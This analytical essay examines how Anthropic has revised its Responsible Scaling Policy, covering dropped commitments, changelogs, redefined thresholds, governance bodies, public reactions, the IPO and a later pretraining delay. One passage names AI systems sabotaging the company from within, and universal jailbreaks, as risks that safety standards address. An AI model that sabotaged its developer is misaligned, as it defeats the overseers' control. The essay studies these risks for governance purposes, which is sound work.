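Critics such as aysja accept that developers should revise their policies as they learn, but not that learning justified abandoning the if-then structure.

Ambiguous tests are a reason to choose a trigger that does not require proof of danger, such as the developer's inability to make a good case for safety. This worked in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could not show that they were unnecessary. The pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold is a reason to involve outsiders in the decision, or to replace one drastic penalty with several smaller ones.

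Only the argument about rivals directly supports dropping a promise to stop, and Anthropic could have made the promise conditional on what rivals do. Karnofsky answers that he does not trust anyone to write a good condition. But Anthropic wrote a condition about its lead over competitors into the appendix of the new policy, so it evidently thinks some conditional promises are possible.

Without the threat of a pause, a developer may work less hard on safety. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit the old RSP with real achievements. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Many teams had to install them, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and agree on which customers to exempt. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something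 very much like the RSP.

He attributes most of this effect to a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported, and less to the prospect of a pause. He expects staff to still work hard to meet public goals if missing them embarrasses the company and counts against people in performance reviews. He compares the old goals for the highest thresholds to a runner's goal of setting a world record, which may lead her to finish more slowly than if she had aimed for a personal best. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will frighten anyone enough. Anthropic had both a public goal and a possible pause when it built the ASL-3 protections, so the episode cannot show which of them produced the effect.

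The Roadmap goal that Anthropic met early, in October 2026, is some evidence for the new approach. Anthropic had aimed to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined, and had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a profitable release.

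Williams and Freund of GovAI defend the revision on different grounds. They reacted badly to it at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They then compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why openly, and add new measures such as the Risk Reports. They preferred the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise on paper that it will not follow.

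Mowshowitz agreed about the honesty, though he still held Anthropic responsible for breaking its word. He thought it was much better to announce the change in February than to make it quietly just before a release. Outsiders who learn early that a promise has been dropped can make other plans.

The comparison depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. If there was no chance of one, Anthropic gave up nothing by saying so. If there was a one-in-five chance, it gave up that chance of stopping a dangerous model in exchange for greater candour, which is a much less attractive trade. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic could have added more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models.

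*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The pause fits Karnofsky's view that a company can stop when it sees good reason to, whether or not it has promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on the pause in advance, and the company can lift it whenever its leaders change their minds.

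## How approval procedures and changelogs have worked in practice

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since September 2023. If approval and publication make a promise harder to abandon, this history should contain some sign of it, such as a proposal that failed or a critic who noticed a weakening early enough to affect the outcome.

The first version of the policy lasted 392 days. In 2026, Anthropic put five versions into effect in 134 days, between 24 February and 8 July. The table lists the notable changes, with the reasons Anthropic gives in version 3.4 and its changelog. A loosening revision permits something the earlier version forbade, or drops a requirement. Anthropic doesn't use these labels, and a few are debatable.

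| Version and date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 Sept 2023 | First policy | – | – |
| 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | Autonomy threshold leads to more testing, no longer to ASL-3 | Loosening | These capabilities do not call for ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Loosening | Teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| 2.0 | Basic security standard stops covering some attacks, including distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs) | Loosening | Models at this level are not yet dangerous enough |
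| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Tightening | Progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to assess risks |
| 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightening | Shows which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security stops covering more kinds of insider | Loosening | These insiders add little to the risk |
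| 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | No promise to pause whatever competitors do | Loosening | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Tightening | More openness, and public goals to push staff |
| 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | New wording of the AI research threshold | Clarifying, arguably loosening | Better reflects what Anthropic meant |
| 3.1 | Says Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Clarifying | Already true under 3.0 |
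| 3.2, 29 Apr 2026 | LTBT may request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Tightening | None |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | Tracks the threat more closely |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Clarifying, arguably loosening | Meant to capture the start of runaway improvement |
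| 3.4 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Loosening | Some material is very sensitive and the company is growing |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier | Loosening | Makes a thorough report easier to produce |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Tightening | None, though it already did so |

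Anthropic has tightened the policy as well as loosened it. Version 3.2 only tightened it, by giving the LTBT more power, and version 2.2 only loosened it, by narrowing a requirement. Versions 2.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.4 did both, which makes their overall effect hard to judge. For example, a new threshold for state weapons programmes is hard to weigh against the loss of a promise about future safety levels.

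The changelog entries also vary in detail. Anthropic explained version 2.0 at length but wrote only a line about the new weapons threshold in version 3.3. To tell whether that threshold had become easier or harder to meet, a reader would need a redline, a copy of the policy that marks every word added or removed since the last version. In late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of version 3.0 would have been little help because Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy.

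### The promise to define the next safety level

In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. The same rule applied to every later level. Anthropic would therefore have to identify the next level's dangers before it had a model that might be close to posing them.

Anthropic ended this promise in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025. In the changelog at the back of the policy, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because it would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. On its web page, however, Anthropic summarized version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the old one.

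Fifty-two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* first reported that the company had not kept an earlier promise to define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. But according to Anthropic's changelog, the company dropped the promise in March 2025, five months after that revision.

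The journalist also asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, saying "We have a defined process in place for making updates to the RSP", and cited the amendment clause.

After publication, Obsolete corrected the article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline linked from its web page. Anthropic also told Obsolete that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist added this reply but answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to the next level. Anthropic had promised to have these before it trained an ASL-3 model. An anonymous commenter on the article defended the company, writing that it had replaced the promise, not just deleted it,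 and had recorded this at the end of version 2.1, though less explicitly on its website.

The charge that Anthropic hid the change is too strong, since anyone who read to the end of the policy could have found it. But the changelog did little to alert people. The journalist seems to have found the change by remembering the old promise when it fell due, and the article did not at first mention the changelog entry. The entry was more useful afterwards, as a record that settled what Anthropic had disclosed and when.

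When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. Because the promise was gone, outsiders had a general description of the ASL-4 thresholds but no tests published in advance to check that conclusion against.

The spokesperson's reply about a defined process is accurate but incomplete. The process determines who must agree to a change but sets no minimum time for making one, so it lacks the delay that made Schelling's absent board of directors effective. Anthropic's Board had approved another revision eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

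### A security requirement and a release date

That revision, version 2.2, changed the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of thieves Anthropic must be able to keep away from its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone, or against a less skilled one acting for a foreign government.

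Anthropic argued in the changelog that neither group mattered much to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological weapons, it was worried about many people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. For automated research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

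The argument about biological weapons is reasonable, but it depends on how likely theft is. A single employee who published the weights online would give everyone access to a model without safeguards.

On its web page, Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote", and accurately named the groups it had excluded. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement so soon before having to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2 describe the central commitment in the same words in their opening paragraphs, so someone who read only that paragraph would not have noticed the change.

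The timing would matter most if Anthropic could not have met the old requirement on 22 May, because it would then have changed the rule about a week before it would have broken it. If Anthropic already had adequate protection against these insiders, it did not need the revision for the release. The changelog doesn't show which was the case. Anthropic could remove this doubt by recording, whenever it loosens a rule, whether it complied with the old text on the day of the change.

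A notice period might also have made a difference in this case. If loosening revisions took effect only after 30 days, version 2.2 would have come into force on 13 June. Anthropic would then have had to meet the old requirement, delay the model's release by 22 days, or release it in breach of the policy. Critics would have had those weeks to object. Board approval and publication of the text did not stop the revision from taking effect before the release.

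### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworked its threshold for AI research more often than any other part of the policy. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to automate all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

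Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

That choice makes the threshold harder to meet. As Anthropic notes in the current policy, doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anyone who understood the threshold in the second sense would have expected Anthropic to reach it earlier.

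Anthropic said on its web page that neither change to the policy in this revision significantly altered the substance. In the changelog, it called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the web page would have had less reason to look at the new wording.

The July revision covered a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed without AI tools but the tools brought it back to its old pace. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, however much the tools have helped, because progress may continue at the same rate. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

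The policy's example of ordinary progress is a ninefold gain each year in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. A developer that made two years' progress in one would see an 81-fold gain. Suppose that progress without AI tools would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and that AI tools restored it to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But under the July wording, the threshold would be met only if Anthropic observed or expected something like an 81-fold gain in a year.

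Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress. Alternatively, models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost.

These definitions affect several other promises. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outside organization review the report. The promise to delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead also applies only once the company has a highly capable model or is about to have one. Anthropic can therefore postpone these duties by redefining the threshold, even if the wording of the promises stays the same.

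Anthropic did at least draw attention to the new definition a second time. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, and the first item is the AI research threshold.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators at METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had reworded a week before that date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the Risk Report.

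The result was so close that small differences in wording or measurement could change it. The July exclusion of steady or slowing progress probably made no difference, because progress was speeding up according to the figures. METR could make its calculation only because Anthropic had given it the private report and other unpublished data. An ordinary reader could not have done the same from a redline or changelog. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

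### How the public learned that Anthropic had met the threshold

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In its 2 November filing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had met it. Zinner points out that in the 2 November filing the company also added that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

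Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary that an AI wrote and an editor reviewed. The policy has no step called activation, so the report probably refers to the determination of 10 November. At this threshold, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and use AI to search those records for threats. It also recommends that developers at this stage protect their models even against their own most privileged staff, but does not promise to do so unilaterally.

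Anthropic did not amend the RSP when it made this determination, so there was nothing for the changelog to record. The policy requires it to discuss its thresholds in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, so after the August report it could have waited until February 2027 to discuss the determination. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but it based the November determination on models it expected to build. People therefore learned of the determination from a document for investors.

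The determination may not trigger every duty linked to the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On that view, Mythos 5.2 is not "highly capable", and the rule that can require outside review does not yet apply to it. The promise to delay development could still apply to a model Anthropic is about to develop, but only if the company has a clear lead. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of the determination, so outsiders who have read the policy still have to wait for the company to tell them how it applies.

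### The Board and the trust

Approval by the Board and consultation with the LTBT could slow or stop a bad revision. The changelog mentions no proposal that the Board rejected and no objection from the LTBT. This is only weak evidence that they never objected, because the changelog lists only the versions that Anthropic adopted.

Anthropic put version 3.1 into force 37 days after version 3.0. In that time, it considered readers' comments on version 3.0, redrafted the threshold, consulted the trust and got the Board's approval. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 each followed 27 days after the previous version. The procedure evidently allows Anthropic to change an important definition in little more than a month, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. Version 3.0 took much longer, since Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year, but nothing public shows how much of that year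 the Board or the trust took.

One approval requirement seems to have caused friction. The first RSP specified tests in advance, which led to the disputed lapse over placeholder tasks in 2024. Anthropic stopped specifying the tests in version 2.0, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance Board approval to be practical. That is a sensible reason for a technical matter, but Anthropic could in the same way remove a rule that was burdensome because it was working.

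Version 3.2 gave the trust powers over Risk Reports and a right to regular briefings, but no new power over changes to the policy. Anthropic did not explain why it made these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the trust asked for them.

There are also doubts about how actively the trust has used its powers. In May 2024, TIME reported that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November. A year later, Obsolete found only four directors on the company's website and concluded that the trust appeared to have fallen short. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article came out. After reading the company's 2026 share prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trust may be better at noticing a flawed procedure than a badly set threshold.

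Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. But the RSP does not require anyone to publish the trust's advice on a revision, so readers can't tell whether the trust welcomed or opposed a change. Anthropic could fix this by stating in each changelog entry whether the trust had agreed.

### Other developers' amendment rules

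Anthropic's rules are fairly demanding for the industry. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year. In the first version of its own framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it expected to revise the framework substantially and would publish substantive revisions as appropriate.

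Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework calls for a discussion of possible improvements every six months. The company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before Microsoft adopts them, and Microsoft publishes them when it adopts them, where it considers this appropriate. All three companies may have changed these rules since.

Anthropic's clause is firmer because it requires the full Board's approval and publication by the day a revision takes effect, whether or not the company thinks publication appropriate. A developer that publishes only "substantive" revisions must first decide which ones are substantive, and Anthropic's description of version 2.2 as minor shows how easily people can disagree about that. None of these rules requires developers to notify outsiders before a change takes effect.

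### The archive of changed goals

Anthropic keeps a fuller record of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, even though it calls the goals there non-binding. *Previous goals* gives the full text of each goal that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed, along with its target date, how confident Anthropic was of meeting it, and an explanation of what happened. The Roadmap itself lists twelve updates between April and October 2026, including one that corrected a mistyped date.

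| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had started two by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| First phase of a very secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
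| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted the goal as met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than paid outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

The archive lets readers check Anthropic's promise to try not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them. The secure research environment is a borderline case. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic extended it by four and a half months, explaining that it had moved people to more urgent security work. When it declared success in October, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls mentioned in the goal. A reader can compare the old text with the update and may disagree that the goal was "achieved".

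Anthropic more clearly loosened its goal on Claude's Constitution, its public statement of how it wants its models to behave. It first promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. Anthropic could therefore revise the document internally and leave the public version unchanged for more than 90 days if it had not yet deployed such a model.

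In October, Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date. It reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and continued to assess its models' behaviour, but had tested its own arguments about the models' safety less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because these checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to stop, and Anthropic was candid about the shortfall.

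The retirement also affected the RSP because, as GovAI explains, Anthropic's promise for the automated research threshold is to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. The RSP's summary of those plans still includes systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, but according to a footnote, the summary adds nothing to the documents it draws on. Anthropic removed the corresponding goal from the Roadmap 22 days before it announced that it had met the threshold. It therefore changed part of its plan for that moment without amending the RSP, and the RSP's changelog does not record the change.

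### What a changelog adds to the cost of revising

A public changelog makes outsiders more likely to notice when a developer weakens a promise. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer would lose 70 if outsiders noticed a revision and nothing if they didn't. If a changelog raises the chance that they notice from 50% to 90%, the expected loss rises from 35 to 63. A developer that stood to gain 50 by dropping the promise would now keep it, while one that stood to gain 80 would still drop it.

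The effect of these records depends on how the company writes them. Anthropic's web page summaries of versions 2.1 and 3.1 gave readers less reason for concern than the changelog did. A change would be harder to overlook if its entry showed the old promise beside the new one, as the Roadmap archive does. It would also help if Anthropic said plainly when a change allowed something it had previously ruled out.

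Even with a perfect record of changes, how much a developer loses by weakening a safety promise depends on how readers respond. A developer may be willing to announce openly that it is weakening a promise substantially if it expects them to do little.

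## What followed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the RSP is the best available test of how people respond when a developer openly weakens a safety promise. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise, announced the change, and explained why. People were paying attention, including some who had argued about the old version for years. If a revision like this harms the developer, there should be signs of it in the nine months that followed.

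### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment to keep the risks from its models below acceptable levels, which implied that it would stop if it could not. GovAI notes that the company deleted this language in version 3.0. The table compares the new policy with the one it replaced.

| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
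| Risks Anthropic cannot keep acceptable | Pause, subject to an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections already in use | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such promise |
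| Safeguards for future models | Outlined two levels ahead | Outlined one level ahead |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | No public list of goals | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Competitors | Escape clause in a footnote | Three promises that depend on what competitors do |

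Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and the anonymous channel for reporting violations. In version 3.0, it also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone who resigned over the revision should therefore have been free to say so.

The Risk Reports are the largest addition in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic promises to cover all its public models in these reports, as well as internal models that pose significant extra risks, including at a minimum any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also describe what it knows about its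 competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to hold back a model whose risks it judged unacceptable, unless it used the escape clause. Now it can, in effect, release such a model as long as it publishes its reasons. GovAI's analysts expect a report explaining a release to provoke a weaker reaction than a broken promise to pause would have.

One of the three promises about competitors applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. Another applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, delaying its own work if necessary. A single secretive competitor could prevent this promise from taking effect, because Anthropic would lack the evidence. The third applies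 when a competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its work.

Because the revision affected only later models, the reaction may have been milder than if Anthropic had dropped the promise a week before releasing a dangerous model.

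### Lost trust and public criticism

The best-supported harm is a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. GovAI's analysts reported in March that some people had lost confidence in Anthropic's promises, and that the company had failed to correct the impression that its promise to pause was binding. On LessWrong, one commenter told Habryka that his view of such policies had held up better than the commenter's own.

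There is less evidence that people had made plans around the promise. The commenter aysja wrote that many had relied on it, for example in choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics, which is some evidence against this claim because many of the people most likely to know of examples were reading the discussion. But someone who joined Anthropic because of the promise might not want to say so publicly, and a legislator may never explain why a bill did not advance. Nobody seems to have surveyed either group.

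Journalists were still mentioning the revision more than six months later. For example, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP about a resignation at Anthropic, includes the removal of the pledge as background. Such coverage helps outsiders learn that the promise is gone, but it harms Anthropic only if those outsiders then treat the company differently.

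The revision also became part of a broader case against Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement* (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the nonprofit's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026).

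The signatories include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts; Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI; a co-founder of the rival developer xAI; and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI progress. Their views differ too much for Anthropic's dropped promise to pause to be the reason they all signed. "Quietly" is also a poor description of the February revision, since Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons.

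### Staff, customers and officials

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of Anthropic's models, left in September 2026 in the most prominent resignation of the period. He accused both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In the remarks AFP quoted, he objected to the race towards AI that can improve itself, rather than to the dropped promise. He considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. On that view, the old RSP would not have been enough either. Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, possibly after it dropped the promise.

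Fortune reported that key staff members had publicly endorsed his warning while remaining at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One was Hubinger, the former defender of the RSP, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Employees can evidently be very worried and still think they do more good inside the company, so the number of resignations may understate their discontent.

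Anthropic also lost support outside the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split with the safety movement that had helped create it. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. They could have made that complaint even if Anthropic had kept the old RSP.

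Any effect on recruitment would be harder to see. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for a responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. If he is right, Anthropic should lose some candidates when it abandons a practice they admired. The company could check by comparing how many safety researchers accepted its job offers before and after February. Outsiders would notice only if candidates said publicly that they had declined a job, which few people do.

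No customer is known to have left because of the revision. Most customers probably care more about how well a model works and what it costs than about what Anthropic would do with a future model. Even those who care about safety would have found the same safeguards on the product on 25 February as on 23 February.

Among public officials, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, came closest to penalizing Anthropic. He urged the company to postpone its share sale until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He helps oversee the city's pension funds, so he has influence over a potential investor. But his concerns went well beyond the promise to pause, and Anthropic went ahead.

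In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator. The bill would affect every developer, and AFP did not link it to Anthropic's revision. It is also unclear whether stricter law would be a loss for Anthropic. The company has said it wants regulation that covers its rivals, though a suspension goes much further than it has asked for.

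Anthropic has warned investors that its caution could hurt it politically. In its October filing, it said its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. If some officials dislike a developer for being too cautious, dropping a promise to pause may please them. The revision could then do the developer little political harm overall, or even help it.

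### The share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the Associated Press put its value near $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

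The offering shows that revising the promise did not prevent Anthropic from raising money. Investors gave it more than $100 billion within nine months of the change.

The high price cannot show what investors would have paid if Anthropic had kept the promise. The company was still private in February, so it had no public share price that could fall on the day of the revision. By November, every buyer was paying for a company that had already dropped the promise. If Anthropic had kept it, investors might have paid more because of its better reputation for keeping its word, or less because it might have to stop selling its best models.

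Much else changed between February and November, and any of it could have moved Anthropic's value by more than the revision did. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) covers events in the first half of the year, ranging from a 19,000-word cautionary essay to a "White House shutdown". Anthropic also released much more capable models.

If the revision had made Anthropic worth 1% less, the loss would have been about $17.5 billion. But the shares rose 17% on their first day, so nobody could detect a 1% effect in the price.

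Even before the sale, reporters were asking whether shareholders would make safety promises harder to keep, as in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026). Public shareholders could raise the cost of a pause by selling their shares when Anthropic announces one, and they soon had an opportunity to do so.

### The delay to the next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage in which he explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. Alignment here means how reliably a model follows people's intentions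 and values. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

Besides the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff.

The shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or taken it as a sign that Anthropic's technology was very advanced. Rumours also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, so the essay may not have caused the whole rise. But shareholders did not punish the company for a short delay. If that holds for longer delays, developers have less to gain by dropping a promise to pause than the cheap-talk argument implies.

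Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic would continue its other research in the meantime, though he thought this figure was slightly too low.

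Both of them could be right, since Amodei was describing how a delay affects a company in a race and Lifland how it affects the arrival of dangerous AI. A delay can badly hurt a developer's competitive position while adding little safety. Anthropic's other new measure may add more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Lifland calculated that doing so throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

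The RSP is not known to have required the delay, so the delay, like the pause in releases, fits Karnofsky's view that a developer can restrain itself without a binding rule. One LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, stressed that the delay came with other expensive steps, especially the transfer of researchers to safety work. Anthropic had also chosen what to improve based on its current models, instead of following a list written in 2023.

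But Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes. The company set the new standard and will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied, but it could also decide that competitors are too close to wait. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Habryka had accused the company of leaving a condition out of the old RSP, that its leaders must think stopping is a good idea. Amodei's statement comes close to making that condition explicit.

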